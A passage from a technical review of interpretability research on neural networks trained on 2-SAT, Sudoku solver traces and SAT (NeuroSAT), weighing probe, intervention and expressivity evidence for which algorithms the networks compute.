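These two omissions could account for most of the gap between 0.0128 and 0.0029, which is about one percentage point. A clause on two different variables rules out a quarter of all assignments, so ten random clauses leave an average of 32 × (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 solutions. Formulas with a single solution should therefore be common. Suppose they make up a third of the satisfiable formulas, with their solutions spread evenly over the 32 assignments. Then TFTFF or TTTFT would be the only solution for

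1/2 × 1/3 × 2/32 ≈ 1 per cent

of all the formulas. The original network makes mistakes on only 0.24 per cent of formulas, so it must handle most of these correctly, perhaps through responses too weak for the trees to count as active.

The disjunctions' score of 0.0029 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the amplified signal is strong enough for any one neuron to determine the answer, the altered network answers "satisfiable" exactly when a solution exists, because the disjunctions cover every assignment. It then disagrees with the original network only when the original is wrong, and 0.0029 is about the upper bound one would expect for the original's error rate of 0.0024.

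In that case, shuffling the 32 assignments among the neurons would give the same score, as long as every assignment still had a neuron. The replacement test would show that the output responds to these neurons roughly as an OR would, but not that the disjunctions assign the right meaning to each neuron. The evidence for those meanings comes mainly from the prediction test, where the disjunctions do worse.

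### Were other algorithms ruled out?

Palumbo and colleagues compared only these two descriptions of the same neurons. They did not test unit propagation, the implication graph method or any other rival algorithm.

If every clause contains two different literals, plain unit propagation has no unit clause to start from and could only guess, so the transformer's accuracy rules it out. That accuracy is consistent with both the failed literal rule and the implication graph method, because each decides 2-SAT perfectly.

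The evidence for enumeration is that the network's hidden neurons depend closely on whether the formula holds under particular complete assignments. There would be no obvious reason for this if the network followed implications. It would still be useful to compare the two explanations directly, by defining states for the implication graph method, such as which literals lead to which others, and measuring how well they predict the same 34 neurons with equally flexible maps.

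To tell whether the network uses the graph method or enumerates assignments, a researcher would have to change a suspected implication inside the network and check whether the answer changes as the graph method predicts. Reading the implication from the activations with a probe would not be enough, because a network that enumerates assignments also contains much of that information. Which of the 32 assignments satisfy a formula determines which implications hold in every satisfying assignment.

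Carefully chosen formulas could also help. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, provide ways to generate 2-SAT formulas with a chosen structure. One type contains a contradiction of the form

ℓ₁ → ℓ₂ → … → ℓₖ → ¬ℓ₁ → ℓₖ₊₁ → … → ℓ_L → ℓ₁.

The first part of this cycle shows that ℓ₁ can't be true, and the second shows that it can't be false. The cycle uses L variables and L + 1 clauses, so a cycle through all five variables needs only six clauses. A researcher could add four more clauses that don't create a shorter contradiction, then give the formula to the existing network. If the network follows implications one at a time, it should do worse on longer cycles. A network that enumerates assignments has to check 32 of them regardless of the cycle's length, so length should matter much less.

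Another of their generators controls the number of solutions. It leaves f variables free and makes each of the others equal to a free variable or its negation, which gives exactly 2ᶠ solutions. With five variables and one free, this takes eight clauses and leaves two solutions. The implication graph method works as well with two solutions as with sixteen, but a network that adds up signals from satisfying assignments should make more mistakes when there are few such assignments, because the total is closer to the threshold.

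Es-sebbani and colleagues used their formulas to test language models and scored only the models' answers. Nobody seems to have used these formulas on the network that Palumbo and colleagues analysed.

### Why the network could afford enumeration

Enumeration is a poor general algorithm for 2-SAT because it takes exponential time, but this hardly matters with five variables. Checking ten clauses against all 32 assignments takes 320 small checks, which a layer of neurons can perform in parallel.

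The implication graph method needs fewer operations, but many of them depend on earlier ones. To find a long cycle, the network would have to combine implications repeatedly, and it has only two blocks to do this in. Enumeration suits this network because it needs many neurons but few successive steps. Training rewarded correct answers on small formulas and did not penalise a method that would be impractical on large ones.

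This is a plausible explanation of what the network learned, but testing it would require training new networks on formulas with more variables. The existing network can't take a sixth variable because it has no learned vector for the new symbol. With one neuron per assignment, ten variables would need 1,024 neurons and twenty would need more than a million. Fewer neurons could be enough if each covered several assignments, but the network would make more errors.

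If accuracy collapsed as the number of assignments outgrew a hidden layer of fixed size, that would support enumeration. If accuracy stayed high at twenty variables, the network would probably have learned something else and would need to be analysed again. The experiment should also vary the number of blocks, since a network might fail on larger formulas only because it had too few successive steps to learn the graph method.

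No such follow-up seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest work, Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), uses a different kind of network. Its attention layer stores information about every pair of items, including pairs of variables, and updates each pair using a third item that links them. For example, if a leads to b and b leads to c, the layer can record that a leads to c. The network applies the same layer repeatedly, and each pass can in principle double the length of the chains covered.

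Mohsenvand trained three networks of this kind on 2-SAT formulas with 2 to 16 variables, using only a yes-or-no answer for whether each formula was satisfiable. On test formulas with 500 variables, two of the networks made no mistakes and the third made one. Half of the test formulas came in matched pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, and the contradiction in the unsatisfiable one was an implication chain of known length. These networks can't be trying every assignment, because 500 variables have about 10¹⁵⁰ of them.

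The implication graph method more likely describes what the network computes. Mohsenvand proves that, with suitable weights, a network of this design can decide 2-SAT at every size by recording which combinations of values are impossible for each pair of variables. Ruling out "a true and b false" is the same as adding an arrow from a to b in the graph. But the proof doesn't show that training found such weights.

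The design also favours this method from the start, because it gives the network a place to store a relation between any two variables. Mohsenvand's networks differ from Palumbo and colleagues' transformer in both architecture and the size of their training formulas, and either difference could explain why Mohsenvand's networks don't enumerate. Training an ordinary transformer on the same formulas with 2 to 16 variables would help separate the two explanations.

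## What does a transformer trained on Sudoku traces compute?

Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT network had only 32 assignments to check, but a network can't solve Sudoku by enumeration. A typical puzzle has about 55 empty cells, and even two possibilities in each would give 36 million billion grids. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) looked for the method that a transformer trained on solver traces uses. They found components that roughly perform two textbook steps, eliminating candidates and detecting naked singles.

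### The training text

The network has eight layers with eight heads each, like the Sudoku transformers of Shah et al. and Giannoulis et al. Its training text came from 2.7 million puzzles. Each token for a placement represents both the cell and its digit, such as "row 3, column 5 holds a 9", so there are 729 placement tokens, one for each variable in Lynce and Ouaknine's encoding. A few other tokens mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess, a failed guess and a solved puzzle.

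The traces come from a randomised version of Norvig's solver. It fills in all available naked singles in random order, and uses hidden singles only when no naked singles are left. If there are no hidden singles either, it picks one of the cells with the fewest candidates and tries its digits in random order. On 150,000 new puzzles, the trained network filled in 98.4 per cent of cells correctly and completed 97.5 per cent of grids without a mistake.

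### Rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the activations at the token that ends the clues, where the network has read the whole puzzle but has not placed a digit. They trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell holds | 81 | About 80% correct at best, from layer 4 |
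| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | Perfect in layers 4 to 6, worse after the last layer |
| Whether a digit is present in a row, column or box | 243 | Perfect from layer 4 onwards |

The 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes (together called units) are enough to work out the candidates. For a given digit and an empty cell, let R be 1 if the cell's row already contains the digit and 0 if it doesn't, and define C and B in the same way for the column and box. The digit is a candidate exactly when it is absent from all three units:

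R + C + B = 0.

A linear probe can add up three directions in the activations and check whether the total is below one half. So if linear probes can read whether a digit is already in a cell's row, column and box, they can also read whether it is a candidate for that cell. One sentence in the paper wrongly says that a digit absent from the row, column or box cannot be a candidate, but the paper's formal definition is correct.

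The angles between the candidate probes fit this explanation closely. If each cell's probe direction is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each of its units, then the cosine between two cells' directions is the number of units they share divided by three. The cosine should be 0.33 for cells that share one unit, 0.67 for cells that share two, and 0 for cells that share none. At layer 6, the measured averages for probes of the same digit were about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02.

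### What the failed probes mean

A solver doesn't need to track which cell holds which digit, so the cell probes alone could make the network's representation of the board seem less precise than it is. Suppose that row 1 has a 5 in column 1 and a 7 in column 4, and row 2 has a 7 in column 1 and a 5 in column 4. If we swap the 5s and 7s in these four cells, every row, column and box still contains the same digits. All 243 unit facts stay the same, as do the candidates in every empty cell, so the rest of the puzzle is identical. A network that keeps only the information it needs for its next moves therefore need not distinguish the two boards.

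The network hasn't lost the digits altogether, because each clue is still in its input and later layers can look it up. The 80 per cent shows only that, at this position, a linear probe cannot fully read the contents of cells.

Something similar had happened with a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Kniazev and Fijalkow recount that researchers found a linear representation of the board only when they changed the probes' target from "black or white" to "mine or theirs". In both cases the network held the information, but the researchers had first looked for the wrong variable. The same algorithm can store its state in several equivalent ways, so researchers should test the others before counting a failed probe against the algorithm.

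Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report probes on an untrained network or on the raw input, which would have been useful because the unit facts are easy to compute. A linear probe could read these facts from a simple tally of the clue tokens by adding nine entries. It could read the digit in each cell even more easily, from a single entry, but the probes on the trained network do worse on cell digits than on unit facts. So the middle layers seem to reorganise the input instead of just copying it. Probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 also work on the others in that range, while probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on later layers.

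The representation seems to last while the network fills in the grid. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes later in the trace, exact accuracy fell towards zero, but the probes for layers 4 to 7 still almost always scored digits that were present above digits that were absent. They attribute the fall to the probes' fixed thresholds, which they had set on sparse grids where most digits were still missing from most units. This is reasonable, but resetting the thresholds and measuring exact accuracy again would have tested it more directly.

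### Editing what the network has stored

To test whether the network uses the unit facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited them in 300 puzzles. For example, if the network's next placement was a 9 in row 3, column 5, they recorded its activations after that placement, when row 3, column 5 and the top middle box all contain a 9. They then copied the values along the probe directions for these three facts into the activations from before the placement. If the network relies on these directions, it should now treat the 9 as already used.

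The effect is measured in logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to the other tokens. Before the edit, the chosen placement had an average logit of 16.8. The edit at layer 4 lowered this average by 24.8 and changed the network's top choice in more than 99 per cent of cases. In 73 per cent of cases, the new top choice was a placement that broke no rule on the original board.

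These figures are less conclusive than they look. The same kind of edit at the earliest point tested, labelled layer 0, already lowered the logit by 14.0, and 72 per cent of the new choices were valid. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the unit representation is absent from the early layers, so something else must cause the drop there, and it may also contribute to the drop at layer 4. They report no control with changes of the same size along random directions, which would show how much of the effect is general disruption. They also don't check whether the edited network does what the solver would do in the edited state, which an interchange intervention would require.

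### Heads that enforce the rules

The evidence about the attention heads has better controls. When attention is averaged over 6,400 puzzles, many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to clues in one box, or in a group of three neighbouring rows or columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated how the output of some of these heads changes the logits. For example, a head that covers a column lowers the logits for placing a digit there if the column already contains that digit, and raises them if it doesn't.

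They then replaced the output of each of three heads, one at a time, with that head's average output over 1,280 puzzles. If a head suppresses repeated digits, replacing its output should make illegal placements more likely in the region it covers but not in another region of the same type.

| Region the head covers | Change in illegal placements' logits there | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|
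| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

All three heads passed this test. The increases make an illegal placement 2.6 to 5.4 times as probable relative to other tokens. The change is modest, perhaps because several heads can cover the same unit and every cell belongs to three units. The network has 64 heads, and Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they don't fully explain how the heads select which clues to attend to.

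A textbook solver crosses out a digit for a cell as soon as one of the cell's units contains it, and finding it in a second unit changes nothing. The heads add and subtract scores instead, so a digit present in two of the cell's units probably ends up with a lower score than a digit present in one. In a naked single, the heads lower the score of every digit except the correct one, which can therefore score highest without the network counting the candidates.

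Kniazev and Fijalkow read off the logits just before the last MLP for 1,073,757 naked singles. The correct digit ranked first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.77 per cent of cases.

### Neurons that choose the cell

To choose the next placement, the network must determine which cell is ready to be filled, as well as rank the digits within each cell. The ranking alone isn't enough because every empty cell has a top-ranked digit, even if it still has five candidates.

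Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the last MLP for neurons that are much more active when a particular cell has exactly one candidate than when it has any other number. They found 91 among the layer's 3,456. These cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

When one of these neurons is active, it raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, about 3 on average according to its output weights. The effect on other cells is close to zero. The final logit for placing digit d in a cell is therefore roughly

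logit(cell, d) = s(cell) + v(cell, d),

where s is the neuron's contribution and v comes from the rest of the network. Since s is the same for all nine digits, it changes how likely the network is to choose this cell but not which digit it would put there.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards with two naked singles each. For the cell the network was about to fill, they set the activity of the corresponding neuron or neurons to its average. The correct placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66, so the network mostly switched to the other cell. This is a strong control because both measurements come from the same board in the same run.

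The drop of 11.4 is much larger than the boost of 3 calculated from the weights, possibly because the boost is the effect per unit of activation. An activation of 3.8 would then produce the whole drop, which would be plausible because the search only kept neurons whose average activation rose by at least 3. The paper doesn't address the discrepancy.

In 1.23 per cent of naked singles, about 13,000 placements, a wrong digit ranks first. Boosting all nine digits equally can't correct this, so either other neurons in the last MLP do, or the network gets these placements wrong.

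It is also unclear how the 91 neurons detect that only one candidate is left. Suppose that 9 is a candidate in some cell, the digits 3 to 8 are not, and 1 and 2 are in doubt. The cell is a naked single if the row contains 1 and the column contains 2, or if the row contains 2 and the column contains 1. But if the row and column both contain 1 and no unit contains 2, the cell has two candidates. The same is true if they both contain 2 and no unit contains 1. Together, the two naked-single cases involve the same four facts as the other two cases, so a neuron that only adds up unit facts can't separate them. A neuron in the 2-SAT network couldn't compute an exact disjunction for the same reason. Some earlier component must turn the three unit facts about each digit into a yes or no, and Kniazev and Fijalkow haven't traced it.

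### Line by line against the textbook

A comparison with Norvig's procedure shows that the paper's account covers only part of the solver, although the abstract describes it as an "end-to-end algorithmic account" of how the transformer solves the task.

| Step in the textbook procedure | What is known about the network |
|---|---|
| A placed digit stops being a candidate in the 20 other cells that share a unit with it | Heads lower the digit's logits in units that contain it |
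| A cell with one candidate left gets that digit | Most of the layers rank the digits, and neurons in the last MLP choose the cell |
| A digit with one place left in a unit goes there | Not explained |
| A cell with no candidates, or a digit with no place left, is a contradiction | Not explained |
| If no rule applies, guess in a cell with the fewest candidates | Not explained |
| After a contradiction, go back to the state before the guess | One preliminary observation |

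The network differs from Norvig's program even on naked singles. In Norvig's program, a cell can be filled once its candidate set shrinks to one digit, so the same set determines both the cell and the digit. The network seems to compute the cell and the digit separately. Kniazev showed this on a board whose only naked single was an 8 by subtracting the direction for 8 in that cell's row at layer 4. The 8 lost nearly all its probability, but the network then favoured other digits in the same cell. A textbook solver would have found that the cell had no candidates left and reported a contradiction. This is only one example, but it is the kind of input on which the rule and the network behave differently.

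Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't report how often the network places a naked single when one is available. That figure would be easy to measure and would give a match error for the rule as a whole.

### Hidden singles and guesses

Many puzzles can't be solved without the unexplained steps. Shah and colleagues found that seven human strategies, including both kinds of single, could solve 1.9 million of the 3 million puzzles in the collection that Kniazev and Fijalkow also used. Singles alone therefore can't solve the other 37 per cent, so the trace solver must guess at least once on each. The share of puzzles that require a guess is probably higher, because the trace solver doesn't use the other five strategies. OpenML (2022), which hosts a copy of the collection, lists the share of puzzles that need only simple scanning as "43", apparently a percentage, but that rating came from a different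 solver.

So a network that had learned only naked and hidden singles would complete at most about 63 per cent of the grids, but this one completes 97.5 per cent. It must also have learned to guess well, to recover from wrong guesses, or to make deductions that its training solver didn't make.

Recovering from a wrong guess is harder for the network than for Norvig's program, which copies the whole state before each guess and discards the copy if the guess fails. The network's failed placements stay in its input, so after a failed guess it has to ignore some of the tokens it normally relies on.

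Kniazev describes a preliminary observation from one puzzle, in which a cell in column 7 had the candidates 1 and 5. The network guessed 5 and reached a contradiction. The board then returned to its earlier state, but when the network was about to guess again, the probe showed that 5 was no longer available anywhere in column 7. After the network placed the 1, the probe showed 5 as available again.

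The reading could be a temporary reminder not to repeat the failed guess. It would be wrong as a statement about the board, because if the 5 doesn't belong in that cell, it must go somewhere else in column 7. The reading might also be left over from the failed attempt and have no effect on the next guess. Removing it and checking whether the network guesses 5 again would help decide between these explanations, but Kniazev doesn't explore the mechanism.

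### How much of the match was taught?

A network that predicts the training text well has to recognise naked singles, because whenever one is available, the next token in the trace is a naked single. If there are several, the solver picks one at random, so the best prediction divides the probability equally among them. If the trained network places naked singles, that is therefore not evidence that it would have discovered the rule by itself.

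The network's internal organisation is more surprising because the traces never list candidates or mention units. The placement tokens are arbitrary symbols that don't indicate whether two cells share a row, so the network had to infer all 27 units from the placements. Shah and colleagues' traces named each cell's row and column but not its box, and their model overlooked easy cells more often when the box made them easy.

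Instead of separate mechanisms for the cell and the digit, the network could also have used a detector for each of the 729 placements. The last MLP has enough neurons for that, but using about one neuron per cell requires fewer, which may be why training produced it.

The order of cells in the traces matters too. Shah and colleagues' model solved only about 1 per cent of puzzles when trained on cells in random order. A more specific test would be to train Kniazev and Fijalkow's network on traces that list hidden singles before naked ones. If the unit facts still appeared but the 91 neurons didn't, the representation would come from the rules of Sudoku and the neurons from the order in which the solver applies its techniques. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied a single trained network and didn't vary its size or its traces.

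## What do graph networks trained on SAT compute?

Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer learned from text that spelled out a solver's moves. NeuroSAT, the message-passing network that Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned from only a one-bit label per formula, which indicated whether the formula was satisfiable. Its activations nevertheless contained complete solutions, and researchers have since proposed several explanations of how it finds them.

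### Solutions from a yes-or-no answer

Selsam and colleagues generated the training formulas in pairs, so that crude statistics would not be enough to tell whether a formula was satisfiable. Their program added random clauses until a formula became unsatisfiable, then made a satisfiable version by negating one literal in the last clause. A formula with 40 variables had almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, so the two formulas in a pair were nearly identical. MiniSat, a standard CDCL solver, needed over a hundred unit propagations per formula.

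After training, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85 per cent of test formulas with 40 variables. It was right on 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable formulas but only 73 per cent of the satisfiable ones, as one would expect from a search that answers "unsatisfiable" unless it finds a solution. The literals' votes, which are averaged to give the network's answer, also fit this reading. For several iterations, nearly all of them are weakly "unsatisfiable". If the network then solves the formula, they suddenly switch to a strong "satisfiable" and stop changing. On an unsatisfiable formula, they stay weak for as long as the network runs.

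When the network switches to answering "satisfiable", the literals' vectors separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments satisfied the formula in 70 per cent of satisfiable cases, so the vectors encoded a solution nearly every time the network answered "satisfiable".

Running NeuroSAT for more iterations helps it solve larger formulas. It solved under 10 per cent of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the 26 iterations used in training, and 25 per cent in four times as many iterations. It also solved 85 per cent of 4,888 formulas that encoded graph colouring and similar problems. Survey propagation on its own solved none of these, so Selsam and colleagues concluded that NeuroSAT uses a different algorithm.

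The architecture alone doesn't determine which algorithm the network learns. Selsam and colleagues trained the same design on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. That network reached 100 per cent accuracy, apparently by detecting the contradictions instead of searching for solutions. Later networks of this type often assist classical solvers. For example, the network in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025) gives a solver a weight and a preferred truth value for each variable.

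### A hexagon and two triangles

Some formulas defeat NeuroSAT however well it is trained. Suppose we want to colour the corners of a graph red or blue so that no edge joins two corners of the same colour. Let xᵤ be true if corner u is red. Each edge between corners u and v then becomes two clauses:

(xᵤ ∨ xᵥ) (¬xᵤ ∨ ¬xᵥ)

A hexagon has six corners and six edges, so its formula has 12 clauses. The formula is satisfiable because the colours can alternate. Two separate triangles also have six corners and six edges, but their formula is unsatisfiable because two of a triangle's three corners must share a colour.

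NeuroSAT starts with one learned vector for all literals and another for all clauses. In both formulas, every clause contains two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. In the first iteration, each clause therefore receives two copies of the same message, so all clauses get the same new vector. Each literal then receives two copies of the same message from its clauses and the same vector from its negation, so all 12 literals still share one vector. The same happens in every later iteration. The hexagon and the triangles also produce the same vectors as each other, so the network has to give both formulas the same answer. It can't produce a colouring of the hexagon either, because each variable has the same vector as its negation.

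The unsatisfiable formula of four short clauses in the third section has the same regularity. NeuroSAT averages its votes, so the number of variables makes no difference, and it must also give this formula the same output as the hexagon. An error on this formula would show a limit of the architecture, not which procedure the network had learned.

This limit rules out several textbook algorithms as general methods for such a network. In the implication graph of a triangle, x₁ leads to ¬x₂, then to x₃, then to ¬x₁. In the hexagon, the chain from x₁ returns to x₁ without passing through ¬x₁. To use this difference, the network would have to distinguish a chain that started at a literal's own negation from one that started at an identical literal elsewhere. DPLL and the failed literal rule must single out one literal to assume, which is impossible when all literals have the same vector.

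Unit propagation needs no such choice, and message passing can carry it out. If we add the clause (x₁) to both formulas, unit propagation colours the whole hexagon and reaches a conflict in the triangle containing x₁.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test describes this limit in general. It starts by giving all nodes of the same kind the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its old colour and its neighbours' colours, until the groups stop splitting. A deterministic message-passing network with identical starting vectors can't separate nodes that end up with the same colour. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives an even smaller pair of formulas, with three variables. The first requires x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃, and is satisfiable, while the second replaces the last condition with x₂ = x₃ and is unsatisfiable.

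Stronger versions of the test assign colours to groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that no fixed k is enough for all of 3-SAT. They construct pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that the test can't distinguish even when k grows in proportion to the number of variables.

This limit has little to do with how hard a problem is to solve. The basic test fails on two-colouring, which is easy. With k = 4, the test distinguishes all planar formulas that differ in structure, even though SAT is still NP-complete when restricted to planar formulas (those whose graphs can be drawn without crossing edges).

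*The Sherali-Adams and Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchies in (Promise Valued) Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Barto, Butti and Dalmau, 2024) helps explain why two-colouring fails. It considers families of problems, each built from a fixed set of allowed constraints. In some families, any two problems that the test can't separate are either both solvable or both unsolvable. Barto and colleagues prove that these are exactly the families that a basic linear program, which lets variables take fractional values, can decide. In two-colouring, the program can give every corner the value ½, which satisfies xᵤ + xᵥ = 1 on every edge, so it accepts a triangle even though a triangle has no two-colouring.

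NeuroSAT's test formulas are much less regular. Their clauses vary in length and their literals appear in different numbers of clauses, so the literals' vectors soon diverge. Peltonen and Wattenhofer found that the test quickly separates most literals in random formulas. Formulas from SAT competitions often needed more iterations, and for some, the test never separated the literals well enough to predict a solution. The limit probably explains few of NeuroSAT's errors on random formulas, but it could matter much more on industrial ones.

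### What randomness changes

Random values can break the tie between identical nodes. *One Model, Any CSP* (Tönshoff, Kisin and colleagues, 2022) presents ANYCSP, a network for constraint problems in general. ANYCSP starts from a random assignment. At each step, it receives the current assignment and, for each possible value of a variable, which constraints would hold if only that variable changed to that value. It outputs a probability for every value and draws a new assignment from these probabilities.

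On the hexagon, the random start will usually give some corners different colours. Even if the network assigns every corner the same probabilities, the next draw can still colour them differently. The network can eventually reach one of the two valid colourings, which is easy to check. On the two triangles every draw fails, but, as with local search, this doesn't prove that no valid colouring exists, so randomness removes the limit only for finding solutions.

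ANYCSP solved 99 of 100 satisfiable benchmark formulas with 250 variables. Walksat solved 87, and probSAT, a newer local search program, solved 92. Each method had ten runs of 10,000 steps per formula. ANYCSP can change any number of variables in one step, and it did much worse on a related problem when Tönshoff and colleagues limited it to one variable per step. We know that ANYCSP searches through complete assignments because its designers built that in, but NeuroSAT has no such built-in procedure.

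### The support of a variable

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked inside NeuroSAT for quantities that SAT researchers already used. The main one is support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one there, so flipping the variable breaks exactly the clauses it supports. In the solution to the first section's worked formula where only d is false, each of the other five variables supports one clause. The variable d supports none, so flipping it breaks no clause. Walksat uses the same count to favor flips that break no other clause.

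Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 iterations on random 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. Two directions accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in NeuroSAT's 128-number vectors. The sign of a literal's coordinate along the first direction gave its truth value, and the coordinate's distance from zero grew with the variable's support.

In successful runs on the denser formulas, 81 per cent of the variables with support 0 fell within the range that Shoham and colleagues assigned. For support 1, 2 and 3, the figures were 76, 84 and 92 per cent, although these ranges overlap. In runs that ended far from any solution, the last three figures dropped to 43, 54 and 61 per cent.

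This is good evidence that support can be read from the activations, but not that NeuroSAT uses it. A run might fail for another reason and leave the vectors disordered, so the poor encoding could be a result of the failure.

Another of their findings follows almost entirely from the architecture. After one iteration, NeuroSAT's assignment exactly matched the majority vote, which gives each variable the value that makes more of its literals true. All the starting vectors are identical and all clauses in these formulas have three literals, so after one iteration a literal's vector can depend only on how many clauses contain it. The same restriction applies to an untrained network, which would therefore have been a useful control.

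Shoham and colleagues also edited the input. In formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, they chose three variables that have the same values in every solution and added one clause that contradicted all three values. The three variables moved into the range for support 0. Adding a clause on three other variables, which left the formula satisfiable, had no such effect. This shows that the stored values respond to a relevant change in the formula, but finding out what the later computation does with them would require changing the activations themselves.

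From these observations, Shoham and colleagues wrote a textbook version of NeuroSAT. It starts from the majority vote, spends 30 iterations computing support, and then repeatedly flips a random variable, favouring those with low support. They describe it as a guide to the network's principles, not an exact copy. During the first 30 iterations, NeuroSAT itself flips tens of variables per iteration, and Shoham and colleagues make no claim about how it chooses them. Training used only 26 iterations, so this unexplained phase may include everything that training directly rewarded. NeuroSAT's later flips also can't be random, because the network is deterministic.

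Shoham and colleagues also trained a simpler network, with 91 per cent fewer parameters, to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. They report the same accuracy, but their detailed results show that the simpler network solved 16 per cent of the hardest random formulas, while NeuroSAT solved 43 per cent. The training target was a compressed copy of the vectors rather than support itself, so even a perfect result would not have shown that support was the essential part.

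### Relaxation and belief propagation

In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) offer a second explanation. They compare the formation of the two clusters to semidefinite relaxation, in which a solver turns arrows until they point towards "true" or "false". Their simplified NeuroSAT used 16 numbers per node and still reached 85 per cent accuracy. It kept that accuracy when they removed the voting layer and classified formulas by how clearly the literals formed two clusters.

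For several hundred random 2-SAT formulas, Hůla and colleagues used the network's vectors after each iteration to compute the semidefinite objective, which measures how well the vectors satisfy the clauses. The objective rose during the run but usually stopped below the value that a semidefinite solver reached.

The rise in the objective is weak evidence that the network uses this particular method. Two opposite clusters that encode a satisfying assignment give the objective its highest possible value, so any solver that ends with such clusters must raise it. Hůla and colleagues also took the direction for "true" from the solutions the network eventually found. A more demanding test would be to predict how each vector moves in the next iteration.

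Training results also suggest that the network does more than follow this kind of objective. When Hůla and colleagues trained a network directly on a relaxed penalty for violated clauses, it classified 73 per cent of formulas correctly. Adjusting the vectors by ordinary gradient steps, without a network, gave an accuracy of about 65 per cent.

The comparison with belief propagation rests partly on how literals near a cluster centre behave. Hůla and colleagues treated closeness to the average "true" or "false" vector as confidence, fixed the variables with the highest confidence, simplified the formula and ran the network again. With 16 random starts, this raised the share of satisfiable 40-variable formulas solved from 89 to 94 per cent. So the distances carry useful information about confidence, but a variable's support would too, because a variable that many clauses depend on is less likely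 to be wrong.

Belief propagation itself did much worse than the network on the same problems:

| Satisfiable problems | Network, one start | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, 40 variables | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| Latin squares, 8 × 8 | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| Latin squares, 9 × 9 | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| Logical circuits | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| Sudoku | 17.5% | 6.0% |

The difference on logical circuits is hard to explain if the network simply runs belief propagation. NeuroSAT's architecture also makes an exact match awkward, because each clause sends the same message to all its literals. Belief propagation computes a separate message for each literal, leaving out what that literal contributed. To match this, NeuroSAT's literals would have to store their own contributions and subtract them.

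Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* that each iteration resembles a gradient step on some unknown objective that measures how many clauses are satisfied. They keep the idea of relaxation but drop the close match with semidefinite programming, because a semidefinite objective has no local optima that could trap a solver, while their networks get stuck and reach different solutions from different random starts.

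The number of violated clauses falls quickly and then slowly during a run, as this would predict. However, the networks in those plots learned from assignments that a separate solver had chosen to violate as few clauses as possible, so they were trained to minimize violations. A version trained only on yes-or-no answers provides better evidence, because nothing in its training defined a best assignment. On unsatisfiable formulas, its clusters gave assignments that violated 2.6 clauses on average, close to the minimum of 1 and far below the 21 for random assignments.

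Both papers mainly show that the networks behave like known constraint-solving algorithms, and that a "true" direction and the networks' confidence can be read out. Mojžíšek and colleagues do not derive the network's update rule from an objective, and leave that to future work.

### Local search, but not clause learning

*G4SATBench* (2023), a benchmark study by Li, Guo and Si, compared graph networks with local search and CDCL. For the local search comparison, it read an assignment from the network after every iteration. At first, many variables changed and the number of violated clauses fell sharply. Later, few variables changed, and the network settled on one assignment even if some clauses remained violated. This happened both in networks trained to find assignments and in a NeuroSAT trained only to classify formulas.

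The pattern resembles GSAT, a local search program that always flips the variable that leaves the fewest clauses violated, but GSAT flips one variable at a time and breaks ties at random. Starting the networks from random vectors changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points. This is consistent with the gains Hůla and colleagues got from many starts, because they counted a formula as solved if any start succeeded.

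For CDCL, the study added clauses that a solver had learned to the formulas. A solver needs only a few steps to finish such formulas. NeuroSAT, trained on the original versions of the harder formulas, improved only from about 78 to 85 per cent. A network trained on formulas with learned clauses reached 100 per cent. (The table's caption assigns these last two figures the other way round, but the text and the argument require this reading.)

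The small improvement is evidence against unit propagation as well as CDCL, since learned clauses help mainly by letting unit propagation go further. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra clauses also made the test formulas unlike those in training. The stronger argument against CDCL is that the network has one vector for each input clause and no place reserved for new ones. Additional training to encourage similar internal representations of a formula with and without its learned clauses changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

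### Are the explanations compatible?

Three of these explanations turn out to involve the same quantity. Let x be +1 for true and −1 for false, and let s be −1 for a literal with a negation and +1 otherwise. The relaxed penalty that Hůla and colleagues used for training then becomes

v = sum over clauses of [ product over the clause's literals of (1 − s·x)/2 ].

A factor is 0 if its literal is true and 1 if it is false, so v is the number of violated clauses. Now let the values vary continuously between −1 and 1. At any complete assignment, the slope of v for one variable depends only on clauses whose other literals are all false. The pull that gradient descent exerts towards the variable's current value is

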